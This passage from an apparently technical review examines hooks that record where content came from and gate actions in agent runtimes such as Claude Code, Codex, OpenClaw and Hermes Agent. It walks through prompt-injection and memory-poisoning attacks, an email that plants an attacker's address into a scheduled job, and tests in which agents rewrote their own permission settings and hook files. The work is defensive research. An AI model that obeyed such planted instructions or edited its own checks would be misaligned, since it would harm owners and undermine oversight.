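Outside developers usually write plugins, and a plugin's code normally starts running with the runtime, before the model makes any call. The plugin is therefore both an artifact to protect and a subject whose own reads and writes need checking. A hook at load time can record the plugin's source but not what its code does later.

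Installing one extension can write several kinds of artifact. Jayaram and colleagues connected a memory system, altk-evolve, to four coding agents. For Claude Code, they used a plugin, some skills and a line in the project's instruction file that imports further text. For Codex, they put a pointer in the global instruction file. Removing the extension's code would not necessarily remove these additions. Li and colleagues list such leftovers as a gap in current agents, because text a package writes to memory or configuration stays there after the owner uninstalls the package.

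### Tool definitions

The runtime's developer writes the definitions of built-in tools, and the operators of MCP servers write the rest. In Claude Code, the names of MCP tools enter the context at the start of a session. By default, according to Anthropic, their full definitions load only when the agent searches for a suitable tool, but a setting loads them all at the start instead. The same definition may therefore load after a search in one installation and at the start of the session in another, so a developer has to check definitions on both routes.

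Tool definitions can also change after the owner has approved a server. Li and colleagues call this a "rug pull", in which a server presents a harmless description at installation and a different one later. The owner's files need not change, because the runtime receives the new text the next time it requests the server's tools. The description of a calendar tool that once listed appointments might now contain an instruction for the model to include the user's recent messages in every request.

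The owner's earlier approval covers the new text if the artifact is "the calendar server's tool", but not if the artifact is the exact description the owner read. The second choice is safer and easy to implement, since the runtime can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool definition and compare it at every refresh. Li and colleagues list a check for changed descriptions among the protections that agents still need. However, harmless corrections also trigger approval prompts, and owners who get many prompts may stop reading them.

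A fingerprint of the tool's description cannot detect a change in what the tool does, because the operator can alter the program without changing the description. The program runs on a machine that the owner's runtime doesn't control, but the runtime can still check what it sends to the tool and record the source of what comes back.

### Configuration

Configuration files hold settings such as which tools need approval, which servers to contact and which hooks to run. The owner, an organisation's administrators, a project's contributors and the agent may all write them. Li and colleagues asked the agents to write their own project-level and user-level settings. In bypass mode, all three products allowed this in all five runs. Gemini CLI also allowed it in all five runs in edits mode, the intermediate permission setting. Five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as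 low as 57%, so the agents can change their own settings but may not always succeed. Li and colleagues did not test whether the products adopt the changed settings.

A setting can change what the model reads without changing any memory file. Anthropic documents a setting that moves auto memory to another folder, which an attacker could use to make the runtime read prepared notes. It also documents one that excludes chosen CLAUDE.md files, which an attacker could use to keep the project's security guidelines out of future sessions. Recording the source of everything in the context would not reveal that removal, because the guidelines would be absent. To catch it, the runtime needs to check writes to the settings file.

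Claude Code uses a custom memory folder specified in a project's settings only after the user has accepted a dialog saying that they trust the project's folder. Anthropic says that the same dialog governs hooks. But trusting a folder is broader than approving a particular file. If the runtime does not ask again when the settings file changes, the user's earlier acceptance will also cover later edits.

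The file that configures the hooks is the most important case. Leaving it out would expose the checks to the kind of edit described earlier, yet a strict reading of "content exposed to the model" would exclude it, because the model may never read it. Maloyan and Namiot include configuration in their set and require permission for any write to it, to the system prompt, or to the files the agent loads when it starts.

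In their review of defences, Li and colleagues rate hooks on tool calls as tamper-proof. Their experiment on settings files shows that this rating depends on the agent being unable to edit the file where the hooks are registered. An organisation can place Claude Code's settings in a centrally managed file, but this protects the hooks only if the agent's account lacks permission to change that file.

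### Summaries

During compaction, the runtime reads every earlier message and writes a summary, usually without a tool call. The summary is a new artifact. If the runtime is recorded as its only source, the record no longer shows that some of the content came from, for example, a stranger's email. Maloyan and Namiot therefore make a summary inherit the provenance of everything it summarises. Under this rule, if the conversation included one email from a stranger, the whole summary is labelled as partly derived from that email, even if it omits what the email said.

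Compaction also triggers reads. According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction and puts it back into the context. An edit made to the file during the session can take effect at that point. The list of skill descriptions does not return, and Anthropic says that only the skills the agent used remain. A check that runs only at the start of a session would therefore miss these changes to what the model reads.

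Long-term memory systems also make summaries. Jayaram and colleagues describe a system that indexes a short "gist" of each record, with a pointer to the full original stored elsewhere. The model reads the gist first and fetches the original only if it needs more detail. The gist and the original are best treated as two artifacts, because an owner may approve a harmless gist without having seen the original. The same system merges similar lessons from many tasks into one guideline, so each of those tasks is a source of the guideline.

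### What counts as one artifact

The examples so far suggest dividing content wherever its parts have different writers or load at different times. By this rule, a skill's description and body are separate, and so are the records in a transcript. Some files also require distinguishing the stored version from the version the model receives. According to Anthropic, Claude Code removes certain hidden comments from a CLAUDE.md file when it loads the file automatically, but leaves them in when the agent opens the file with its reading tool. A scan of the automatically loaded text would miss an instruction hidden in such a comment, which the agent could still read later.

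Even a careful division fails if the check considers each piece alone. Gao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,227 memory-poisoning cases, some of which spread the attack over several records. In one example, an attacker says in separate conversations that there are two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that it is at a certain address, which the attacker controls. Each statement is plausible, but together they may lead the agent to send the company's software to the attacker.

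Without defences, the ten models tested gave the attacker's intended response in about 55% to 67% of all cases. Checking each record for consistency before saving it greatly reduced attacks that used a single, openly harmful record. It was much less reliable against attacks split across several records and against records that did harm only in a particular later situation.

Gao and colleagues measure a record's influence by removing it. Let r be the model's response with all the retrieved records, and let d be the distance between two responses. The influence of record i is Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ), where r₋ᵢ is the response without that record. For a pair of records, they calculate

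Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ),

where r₋ᵢⱼ is the response without either one. Suppose the distance is 1 when the response changes and 0 when it doesn't. If the attack needs both records, removing either one changes the response, and so does removing both, which gives Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A positive value thus indicates records that work together.

However, if two records contain the same harmful instruction and either is enough to produce the response, removing only one changes nothing. Both Δ values are then 0, but removing both records changes the response, and Ω is −1. An investigator who removed one record at a time would conclude that neither mattered. An owner who deletes a poisoned memory while a copy remains in a transcript or summary may make the same mistake.

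## The ten hooks and what each one does

Maloyan and Namiot number their hooks H1 to H10. The first five are update hooks, which record where artifacts came from, and the other five are gate hooks, which can stop an action. The health-check attack from the earlier test passes through five of the ten. In an email, the attacker recommends a daily health check and includes a web address they control. The agent saves a note about it, and days later the owner asks the agent to set the check up.

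### The update hooks

The inbound hook (H1) runs when the email arrives and attaches a source tag with the channel, person and device. The hook takes these from the identity that the email gateway authenticated, so writing "this is from the owner" in the email does not change the tag. The model has no operation for editing the tag.

OpenClaw's memory pipeline then summarises the email into a note that still contains the address. The memory-write hook (H2) gives the note the provenance of everything that contributed to it, including the email. When the owner makes the request, the runtime retrieves the note, and the memory-retrieval hook (H3) registers it as an influence on the next action that reaches a gate. None of these hooks refuses anything. The attacker's address is now in the context of the owner's session, but the runtime has a record of who supplied it.

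Skills, plugins and MCP entries have two update hooks. H4 runs when one is created or changed, and gives it the provenance of the content that shaped it. If Alice's agent writes a skill because a stranger in a group chat asked for it, the skill inherits the stranger's tag. H5 runs when the runtime loads the item, and adds its manifest and body to the influences on the agent's next actions.

Update hooks run as side effects of actions the runtime has already allowed. When an agent tries to create a skill, a gate hook first allows or blocks the action. If the action is allowed, H4 records the skill's provenance.

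None of the hooks is named for tool results, although web pages and local files usually enter the context that way. Compacting the context and resuming a saved session also lack named hooks. Maloyan and Namiot count tool results as artifacts and require a hook on every read, so H1 presumably has to cover more than messages. They plan to attach H1 where OpenClaw wraps outside content, but they do not say which hook would restore the provenance of a local file that the agent wrote last week and opens today. A developer who overlooks this case would probably get needless refusals rather than an unnoticed security gap, because the design treats any artifact without a source tag as untrusted.

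### The gate hooks

The model responds to the owner's request with a tool call to create a scheduled job that sends its reports to the attacker's address. The tool-call hook (H6) registers the text of the call as an artifact. H6 also decides whether to allow some kinds of action, but the scheduler hook (H9) decides on schedule changes. H9 finds the note among the influences on the call and reads the tag from the email. It denies the call unless the owner has issued an attestation, a one-time approval of that exact action.

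OpenClaw's April code already reserved the scheduler tool for the owner, but this does not stop the attack. The owner asked for a health check, so the runtime treats the call as the owner's. The scheduler accepts any web address as the destination for a job's reports. The owner can see that the agent is calling the scheduler, but not that the address came from a stranger.

The other gate hooks cover shell commands on the host machine (H7), file writes outside the agent's temporary scratch space (H8), and outbound messages and network traffic (H10). H8 is the hook that can refuse a change to the owner's shell configuration. It has to act when the agent writes the file, because the agent's runtime has no hooks in the owner's terminal.

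A gate must also check the action in its final form. Before running a call, a runtime may fill in default values, replace aliases and validate the arguments. If the gate runs before these steps, the runtime could execute something different from what the gate checked. Maloyan and Namiot therefore place the scheduler gate after the function that normalises a new job and before the runtime submits it. They identified this position in OpenClaw's source code but had not changed the code.

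### Which actions need a gate

In this design, an action is consequential if its effect leaves the agent's process, outlasts the session or changes something that another party will later read. The specification lists 26 kinds of action and assigns each to a single gate hook.

| Gate hook | Kinds of action |
|---|---|
| Tool-call construction (H6) | Create, modify, load or execute a skill; install, modify, load or execute a plugin; install, modify or load an MCP server; call an MCP tool; write a manifest; read the contact list |
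| Shell command (H7) | Run a command on the host machine |
| File write (H8) | Write a file outside scratch space; change the configuration, the model-router settings, the system prompt or the agent's startup files |
| Scheduler (H9) | Create, modify or remove a scheduled job |
| Outbound traffic (H10) | Send a message; send other network traffic; issue an outbound attestation |

A table is easier to audit than a general promise to check everything, because an auditor can take each kind of action and look for its hook in the code.

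The list is closed, so the runtime denies any action whose kind isn't on it. If a developer adds a tool that unlocks the owner's front door, the tool won't work until someone has classified it, whereas with an open list it would work without a gate until someone remembered to add one. Maloyan and Namiot compare the closed list to seccomp-bpf, a Linux facility that limits which requests a process may make to the operating system's kernel. The drawback is that new features fail at first, which may tempt developers to classify them hastily.

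The specification gives two versions of this default. One denies anything outside the list that changes state, and the other denies any kind of action missing from the table. The second version would prevent the agent from opening a local document, which changes nothing but is not in the table, so the first is more sensible to implement.

The table also covers reading the contact list, which falls outside the definition of a consequential action because it changes nothing outside the process. The design gates these reads anyway and by default allows only ten in any 24 hours, probably to keep a hijacked agent from collecting the owner's contacts.

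Two entries need care in practice. The gate on shell commands exempts a documented list of permitted commands, so their safety depends entirely on whoever wrote the list. A familiar command such as "find" looks harmless but can delete files and start other programs. The entry for sending messages makes no exception for replies to the owner. If the owner is using Telegram and a stranger's note is in the context, a strict implementation would require an attestation before the agent could answer.

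### Loading a skill and using it

H6 decides only whether the runtime may load a skill. When a skill or plugin runs, the design requires the runtime to turn each side effect into a new action and send it to the matching gate. For example, if the morning-news skill runs a shell command and then sends an email, the command goes to H7 and the email to H10. The same applies to MCP tools, so a call that passes H6 can be checked again when the runtime sends data over the network.

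The mail skill in *PACE* showed that the facts that matter may not exist when a skill is loaded. If approval to load also covered later effects, an attacker would only need to get one harmless-looking skill approved. Separating the two approvals works only if the skill's code acts through the runtime, because a gate cannot run for an effect that the runtime never handles.

### Does saving a memory need permission?

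The specification is inconsistent about whether saving a memory is a consequential action. The definition appears to cover it, because a saved memory outlasts the session, but neither the gate table nor the written list of consequential actions mentions it. The only hook for saving a memory is H2, an update hook, and update hooks never refuse an action.

Read literally, the text forbids all memory writes. Saving a memory changes state and has no listed kind, so the runtime must deny it. H2 would then have nothing to record, and the agent would have no long-term memory. Maloyan and Namiot cannot intend this, because in their example the runtime saves the note and the scheduler gate later refuses the job.

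They more likely intend memory writes to be an exception, where H2 records the sources at the time of the write and a gate uses that record later. This reading fits the purpose of update hooks and matches their reference code, which tests the path to the scheduler. But a developer who adopts it has to write the exception into both the definition of consequential actions and the default denial.

Saving a memory might instead count as writing a file. Hermes Agent keeps its built-in memory in two files, so H8 would apply if they lie outside scratch space. The owner would then have to approve the note about the health check before the runtime saved it, and the attack would stop there. But a runtime that kept the same note in a database might not trigger H8. Protection would then depend on the storage format, which seems unlikely to be the intended design. The specification also lists memories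 and files outside scratch space as separate types of artifact.

The last reading relies on H6, because an agent often saves a memory through a tool. The table has a matching kind for a tool supplied by an MCP server or a plugin, but not for a built-in memory tool. This reading also doesn't cover notes that a background process saves without a tool call.

When the agent adds a memory, it is enough to record the write without refusing it, provided that a later gate uses the memory's tag. Deletion is harder to handle because missing text has no tag, as with the excluded security guidelines discussed earlier. Suppose Alice's agent has a note that her supplier never changes its bank details by email, and a stranger's email leads the agent to delete that note. In a later session, neither the note nor the stranger's email is in the context, so a gate that checks only the sources of the text there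 detects nothing wrong.

A developer could close this gap by letting H2 record additions but sending deletions to a gate. Replacing each deleted note with a tagged marker would also preserve the evidence, but the tag could then force the owner to approve many unrelated actions.

### Hooks in Claude Code and Codex

Blocking hooks are now common in coding agents. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenHands and GitHub Copilot let a hook stop a tool call. Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent also have such hooks, but they differ in which calls reach the hook and what happens when the hook fails.

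Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events for Claude Code, including the start of a session, the submission of a prompt, a change to a configuration file and compaction. "PreToolUse" is the closest equivalent to a gate hook. It runs before a tool call and can block it. It covers both built-in and MCP tools, including when a sub-agent calls them. Another event can block a skill that the user invokes by name.

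A matcher selects by name the tools that trigger a hook, and a small mistake in it can disable the check. For example, a matcher meant to cover every tool from a memory server needs a wildcard at the end. Without it, "mcp__memory" matches none of those tools, so the hook never runs and the calls go ahead without the check. Coverage also changes between versions. Claude Code can start shell commands through a tool called Monitor, but hooks that match the ordinary shell tool run for those commands only in version 2.1.314 and later.

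Developers can narrow a hook further so that it runs only for certain commands, such as those that delete files. Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and advises owners to use the permission system when they need a firm denial.

Since version 2.1.295, a developer can choose whether the action continues or stops when a command hook or an HTTP hook fails. HTTP hooks let it continue by default. A hook that calls an MCP tool also lets the action continue if the tool returns an error. These hooks don't run when a session first starts, because the MCP servers aren't yet available to them, so they can't meet Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that mediation include initialization. Anthropic recommends a command hook for anything needed at launch.

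Such a hook can still block unwanted actions in practice. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, used one to stop Claude Code from adding outdated software packages to a project. An agent can add a package either by editing the project's package list or by running a package manager such as npm, so the hook checks both routes. It blocks outdated versions and tells the model which version to use instead. In tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to add an outdated version in 42 of 144 valid runs. In 39 of those 42, the hook rejected the attempt and the agent finished with the latest release.

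Sharma and colleagues call their design a guarantee, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. They attribute the failures to corner cases in environment management and in how package managers choose versions. The model was also making ordinary mistakes, not trying to avoid the check, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who looks for a third route.

Codex has fewer events. OpenAI's *Hooks* listed ten as of May 2026. One of them, PreToolUse, can block shell commands, file edits and MCP tool calls. OpenAI calls it "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. The hook does not run for web searches, and it misses some shell commands that use a newer execution mechanism.

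A hook in Codex can also fail without stopping the call. In Claude Code, a hook can return "ask" to request the owner's decision. Codex recognises this value but does not support it, so it marks the hook as failed, reports an error and continues with the call. A security script that works in Claude Code could therefore fail to protect its owner in Codex.

Codex protects hooks against tampering by recording a hash of each hook the owner has reviewed. If a hook's definition changes, Codex skips it until the owner reviews it again. This keeps an attacker's new hook from running, but any edit to an existing gate also disables it until that review. Hooks that an organisation manages centrally do not need this review.

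### Hooks in Hermes Agent and OpenClaw

Hermes Agent has the clearest rule for failures. According to Nous Research, the agent blocks a tool call if the "pre_tool_call" function raises an error or exceeds its time limit, which is 30 seconds by default. The function can also send the call to the owner for approval, and a refusal, timeout or error during approval blocks the call too. For most other hooks with a time limit, the agent skips a function that takes too long and carries on.

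The same hook lets plugins rewrite a tool's arguments. Each plugin receives the model's original arguments, and the runtime merges the changes afterwards. So one plugin might approve a payment to a known address while another replaces the address. Nous Research describes no second check of the merged arguments. Maloyan and Namiot avoid this ordering problem by placing their gates after normalisation.

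Hermes Agent has a hook that can discard or rewrite an incoming message before the agent sees it. This goes further than H1, which only records. But the hook does not run for messages the owner types at the local command line.

OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* describes hooks for tool calls, messages, sessions, installations and startup, among other events. One message hook observes incoming text, and another can rewrite or cancel an outgoing message, which makes it a partial equivalent of H10. A third hook can stop the runtime from saving a message to the transcript, but OpenClaw warns that it does not prevent a tool from running. This hook must return its result immediately. If a developer writes it to wait for a reply from another service, the runtime ignores the result and logs a warning.

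OpenClaw's built-in approval step for shell commands is the nearest equivalent to H7. A plugin can add a similar step. In OpenClaw's example, the plugin requests approval before each shell command and allows 60 seconds for an answer.

Because the built-in approval step ignores the source of the data, the owner can judge only the visible command. If the agent asks to download a script, the request shows the web address but not that the address came from an email three weeks ago. H7 would have that information and could block the download without asking the owner. Approval still stops attacks that look suspicious, but it is weakest when the address looks like the one the owner expected.

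### What the products lack

The products have a hook near most of the ten positions, but the hooks do less than the design requires.

| Hook in the design | Nearest documented hook | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound message (H1) | Message hooks in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent; prompt submission in Claude Code and Codex | A source tag that stays with the text |
| Memory write (H2) | The hook before a tool call | The sources of the text, and writes made without a tool call |
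| Memory retrieval (H3) | Claude Code's event for loaded instruction files | Other automatic recall; Codex and Hermes Agent list no event for it |
| Skill, plugin or MCP change (H4) | The hook before a tool call; OpenClaw's installation hooks; a Hermes Agent event that reports a skill's provenance | The sources that shaped the new text; the Hermes event only observes |
| Skill, plugin or MCP load (H5) | Claude Code's event for skills that the user invokes by name | Separate records for the manifest and the body |
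| Tool call, shell, file and scheduler gates (H6–H9) | The hook before a tool call, in all four products | Effects that a tool's own code has after the call starts |
| Outbound traffic (H10) | OpenClaw's hook for outgoing messages; the hook before a tool call | Connections that a tool's own code opens |

Memory retrieval has the weakest coverage, and it is where a delayed attack re-enters the context. The scheduler also has no gate of its own in Claude Code, Codex or Hermes Agent, so a hook intercepts a new job only if the agent creates it through a tool the hook covers.

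A larger difference is in the information the gates receive. In Hermes Agent, the function that can block a call receives the call and identifiers for the session and turn. The hooks in Claude Code and Codex receive similar details. None of these inputs identifies the outsiders whose text influenced the call.

A developer could build part of this record in Hermes Agent. One hook could store the sender of each incoming message, and the hook before a tool call could look up every sender in the same session. But if the agent saved some of that text to memory and loaded it in a later session, the new session's list of senders would not include the person who wrote it. The developer would also have to attach sources to each saved note, and the products have no ready-made hook for that.

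### One path for every tool

If built-in tools, plugins and MCP servers each have their own permission checks, an attacker can look for the weakest one. Two runtimes described in August 2026, Metis and Agentao, send all three types of tool through the same check.

In Metis, every tool belongs to one registry, and a single gate returns "allow", "ask" or "deny" before a call has any effect. According to *Metis*, the gate applies its rules in a fixed order. In planning mode, it applies that mode's limits first, so an old permission cannot authorise a change. Next, it applies the checks on protected paths and secret files, even if the user has chosen to bypass ordinary permissions. It then checks the user's rules, the folders the agent may use and the default for the current mode.

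When the model proposes several calls at once, Metis settles every pending question before starting any of the calls. A user can therefore reject the third call before the first has run, though the rejection doesn't automatically cancel the others. A skill can change the model's instructions and the tools it sees, but it has no separate route to those tools. Sub-agents receive a copy of the gate and a reduced registry.

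*Metis* tested the gate's decisions on ten prepared cases across five ways of invoking it, without carrying out the actions, and every decision matched the expected answer. In a separate experiment, the gate and the reduced registry together blocked a sub-agent's unauthorised action and hid five tools that the sub-agent could have used to escape its limits. With both protections removed, the action succeeded and the tools were visible. The mechanisms worked in the chosen cases, but there were too few cases to establish that every route reaches the gate.

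The gate also has documented weak points. In bypass mode, Metis can run a classifier on calls that have passed the fixed checks, but if the classifier fails, the call goes ahead. Repeated automatic denials can trigger a prompt to the user, so an attacker who keeps trying may get another chance. Because each tool declares its own permission needs, the gate can wrongly allow a plugin that declares itself harmless and then deletes files.

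Agentao (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) is a runtime built to be embedded in another application, called the host. It separates the actions a model proposes from those the host authorises, and it places local tools, plugins, MCP servers and sub-agents under one "common authority boundary". The runtime can ask the user to confirm an action, and it records structured events so that someone can later inspect or replay what happened. Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee and say the runtime still depends on secure tools and careful policies.

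A single path prevents an agent from avoiding a check by switching from a built-in tool to an MCP tool, but it doesn't by itself identify where the content of a call came from. Metis decides based on the session's mode, the user's rules, file paths and the call's input. Jin and colleagues add the tool's origin, which is separate from the origin of the text in its arguments. In the health-check attack, the tool is legitimate and the owner has asked for the job. If the owner's rules allow new scheduled jobs, a gate using only these criteria could approve the attacker's address.

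## From recorded sources to a decision

Each gate hook applies the same test to the record that the update hooks have built. Maloyan and Namiot define this test in set notation, which also lets readers work out what happens when a hook is missing.

### Source tags and provenance

A source tag is a triple of channel, person and device, such as (email, stranger, unknown device). The owner chooses which pairs of person and device to trust. Every tag containing a trusted pair belongs to the trusted set T, whatever its channel. Maloyan and Namiot don't trust whole channels because one channel can carry messages from both the owner and contacts the owner doesn't trust.

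For each artifact b, the runtime keeps two sets of tags. The set τ(b) holds the tags that b received when it entered from outside. The set Π(b) is its provenance, meaning every tag that contributed to it. For content that has just arrived, Π(b) = τ(b). When the model or the runtime derives something new from artifacts b₁ to bₙ, the new artifact's provenance is the union of theirs:

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

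The function f can be copying, summarising, translating or any other operation. Adding more of the owner's text therefore never removes a stranger's tag. Maloyan and Namiot adapted this rule from Denning's 1976 work on information flow between program variables.

### The causal set

When the model proposes an action α, the runtime has to decide which artifacts influenced it. The design counts everything the model could have used. The runtime keeps a running set Pₜ of the artifacts whose content has appeared in the context since the session began. A summary made during compaction takes the place of the messages it covers. The causal set adds the action itself:

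causal(α) = Pₜ ∪ {the call's arguments, the text of the call}

The provenance of the action, Π_α, is the union of the tags of everything in the causal set. If the runtime detects that it cannot list every contributor, for example because a skill ran in a sandbox it doesn't monitor, it marks the set as undefined and the gate denies the action.

An email that the model ignored still counts as a cause under this definition. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) justifies a similar rule on the grounds that no general procedure can decide whether a text materially influenced a model's later decisions. A text can influence a call without any of its words appearing there, even in paraphrase. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent is instructed to run a certain tool if an email mentions the word "urgent", so the email determines whether the agent runs the tool.

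### Approving one exact action

The owner can approve an action that has untrusted sources. To tie the approval to that action alone, the runtime computes a digest:

δ(α) = H(kind, causal set, arguments, target, owner's device)

H is a hash function, SHA-256 in the reference code. In practice, nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The runtime sorts the causal set and writes the arguments in a fixed format, so the same action always gives the same digest. Changing the web address in a job changes the digest.

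An attestation contains this digest, a single-use random number (a nonce), an expiry time and the issuer's identity. The gate accepts it if the digest matches the proposed action, the attestation has not expired, the issuer is a trusted person who matches the device the action will run under, and the nonce has not been used before. The runtime then records the nonce as spent. Without this step, one approval of a 100-dollar payment would allow the same payment repeatedly until the approval expired.

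Attestations arrive from a companion device over a channel that the model cannot write to. If the owner types "yes" in the chat, the reply enters the context as an ordinary artifact and does not count as approval.

The digest includes the causal set, so the approval covers the context as well as the action. If another email enters the context before the job is created, the digest changes and the approval no longer matches. A developer would probably have to hold the call while the owner decides, because asking the model to propose it again would produce a new call text and therefore a new causal set.

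### The allow rule

The gate combines these definitions in one rule:

Allow(α) ⇔ kind(α) ∈ C ∧ wf(α) ∧ (Π_α ⊆ T ∨ attest(α))

C is the closed list of action kinds, and wf(α) means that the runtime knows every contributor and has at least one recorded source for each. The gate allows an action if and only if its kind is on the list, every contributor has known provenance, and either all the sources are trusted or the owner has approved this exact action. The owner's approval can replace only the trust condition, so it cannot permit an action of an unlisted kind or one influenced by text of unrecorded origin.

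The rule ignores the content of the text, so a friendly newsletter and an obvious attack get the same treatment if both come from strangers. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) gives a formal argument for relying on sources rather than wording. The theorem concerns filters that decide whether to use a memory based only on its content and the current query. It assumes that fluent text close in meaning to any query exists, and concludes that an attacker can write an on-topic entry that passes the filter and contains a false claim. The proof doesn't fully establish this, because a filter that rejected every memory would be an exception, though a useless one. The argument is more convincing for filters that admit any sufficiently relevant and natural text.

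### The health check, step by step

In the health-check attack, let o be the owner's tag (owner-direct, owner, owner's device) and let x be the stranger's tag (email, stranger, unknown device). T contains o but not x. The table omits the system prompt, which carries o and would not change the result.

| Event | Artifact | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email arrives (H1) | Email e | {x} |
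| The runtime saves a note about it (H2) | Note n | {x} |
| Days later, the owner asks for the health check | Request r | {o} |
| The runtime retrieves the note (H3) | Note n joins Pₜ | {x} |
| The model writes the call (H6) | Call text c | {o, x} |

When the call reaches the scheduler gate (H9), Pₜ = {r, n}. Adding the call text c and the job's settings j gives causal(α) = {r, n, c, j}, so Π_α = {o, x}. Creating a scheduled job is on the list, and every contributor has recorded provenance. But x is not in T, so not all the sources are trusted, and the owner has issued no attestation. The gate therefore denies the call.

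Maloyan and Namiot tested this case in a small program that connects five of the hooks to stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduler functions. The gate denied the attacker's job and identified the email's sender as the untrusted source. It allowed a job that came only from the owner.

### The same attack without the retrieval hook

Suppose a developer leaves out H3. The runtime still copies the note into the context, and the model still reads it and writes the same call with the attacker's address. But the runtime has not added the note to Pₜ, so Pₜ = {r}, and the call text and the job's settings inherit only the owner's tag. The causal set is {r, c, j}, so Π_α = {o}. Because o is in T, the gate allows the job.

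Every other hook worked. The note's record still contains x, but the gate never looks up that record because the note is not in the causal set. The precaution for undefined causal sets doesn't help either, because the runtime cannot detect that anything is missing. Recording every write therefore cannot protect the owner if the runtime fails to record what the model reads.

If H3 runs but the memory-write hook, H2, does not, the new note joins the causal set with no recorded source. The action then fails the wf condition, and the gate denies it. For new content, the owner will notice the refusal caused by a missed write but not the approval caused by a missed read.

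Edits to existing content are an exception. If the agent changes one of the owner's notes by a route that has no hook, the record still shows only the owner's tag, so the gate will treat the stranger's new text as the owner's.

### What the soundness theorem assumes

Maloyan and Namiot prove a soundness theorem for this design. Under seven assumptions, every action that the gate lets through either has only trusted recorded sources or has a fresh attestation, issued by a trusted person for exactly that action, whose nonce the runtime used up before the action took effect.

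| Assumption | What must hold | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Every read or write of an artifact passes through one of the ten hooks | The retrieved note goes unrecorded, as above |
| Tags | H1 sets tags from an authenticated source, and the model cannot edit them | A stranger's email enters with the owner's tag |
| Causal set | The set contains every contributor, or the gate denies | The runtime forgets an old email that is still in the context |
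| Channel | Attestations arrive only over the protected channel | A hijacked model approves its own action |
| Authentic grants | The runtime verifies who issued each attestation | An attacker forges one in the owner's name |
| Nonces | The record of used nonces is permanent, and simultaneous actions cannot share one | One approval permits two payments |
| Hash | Two actions cannot share a digest, and the format is fixed | An approval for one action fits another, or a valid approval fails to match |

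Three of the assumptions, those about mediation, tags and the causal set, concern the record of sources. The other four concern the owner's approval. The assumptions about tags and the causal set depend on mediation, because the runtime cannot tag content that enters without passing through a hook or count a read it never observed.

Like David and colleagues' guarantee, the theorem assumes complete mediation. Given that assumption, the proof is short because the causal set contains every contributor, no step drops a tag, and the rule allows only trusted or approved actions. Nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that a real runtime satisfies the assumption. The theorem does not apply to a runtime without H3.

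An allowed action can be harmful even where the theorem applies. If Alice copies a paragraph from a stranger's website into her own message, the paragraph gets her tag and the gate treats it as trusted. A mistaken approval also counts as valid under the theorem.

### How far the design has been tested

Maloyan and Namiot wrote 42 automated tests for their reference code:

- 23 test the gate's decisions, including its refusal of a reused attestation.
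- 3 replay the usual result of the health-check probe in a simulated runtime. The simulated runtime creates the job when it has no defence or only a warning in the context, and denies it when the gate is on.
- 13 check that the cited lines of OpenClaw's code are still where the argument needs them to be.
- 3 run the five connected hooks.

The 13 source checks show that certain code exists. They do not rule out other code that reads or writes the same artifacts, so, as Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge, they do not prove complete mediation. The other five hooks are not yet connected to the path of a real action.

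The earlier probe of one unnamed model tested OpenClaw's warning, not the gate. The attack succeeded in 19 of 20 single-shot runs and 7 of 10 two-stage runs. With so few runs, these results are consistent with true success rates as low as about 75% and 35%, respectively. Neither result is evidence that the gate works in a deployed agent or against an attacker who adapts to it.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a broader benchmark of delayed attacks, covers five models, 101 attack tasks, two production runtimes and three defences. Maloyan and Namiot have registered a plan for a larger study. They plan at least 200 runs for each combination of attack and defence, with 50 harmless turns before the attack takes effect. They also plan to include 50 ordinary tasks to measure how much useful work the gate prevents.

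### One email can affect every later action

That last measurement matters because the design may require far too many approvals. Suppose Alice's agent reads a newsletter at 9 a.m. The newsletter stays in Pₜ for the rest of the session, so every later consequential action has an untrusted source. If the agent takes thirty such actions that day, Alice must approve all thirty, including those unrelated to the newsletter. Compaction doesn't help, because the summary inherits the newsletter's tag.

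A new session starts with an empty Pₜ, but tags can return through memory. Any note the agent saves after reading the newsletter inherits the newsletter's tag, even if the note is about Alice's dentist. When the runtime retrieves that note in a later session, that session also has an untrusted source. After some months, much of the agent's memory could carry tags from strangers' content. The design includes no general way to remove a tag, because an attestation permits a single action and leaves the record unchanged. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* does allow a separate procedure outside the model to clear content as safe.

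OpenClaw now uses a narrower rule. According to its documentation, once a tool returns content from the network, the runtime marks every later assistant message in that turn as tainted. It treats those messages as untrusted when deciding what to keep in memory, and drops untrusted candidates before asking a model to consolidate the rest. Limiting the mark to one turn avoids much of the over-tagging. But the next turn's context will often still contain the web page, so the model can act on it in messages that are not marked. OpenClaw also notes that these exclusions do not stop a tool from writing directly to a memory file.

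### What owners do with approval requests

Frequent requests would matter less if owners judged them well. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from raw invoice rows. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only from the file's history.

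Each participant used one of four approval screens:

| Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

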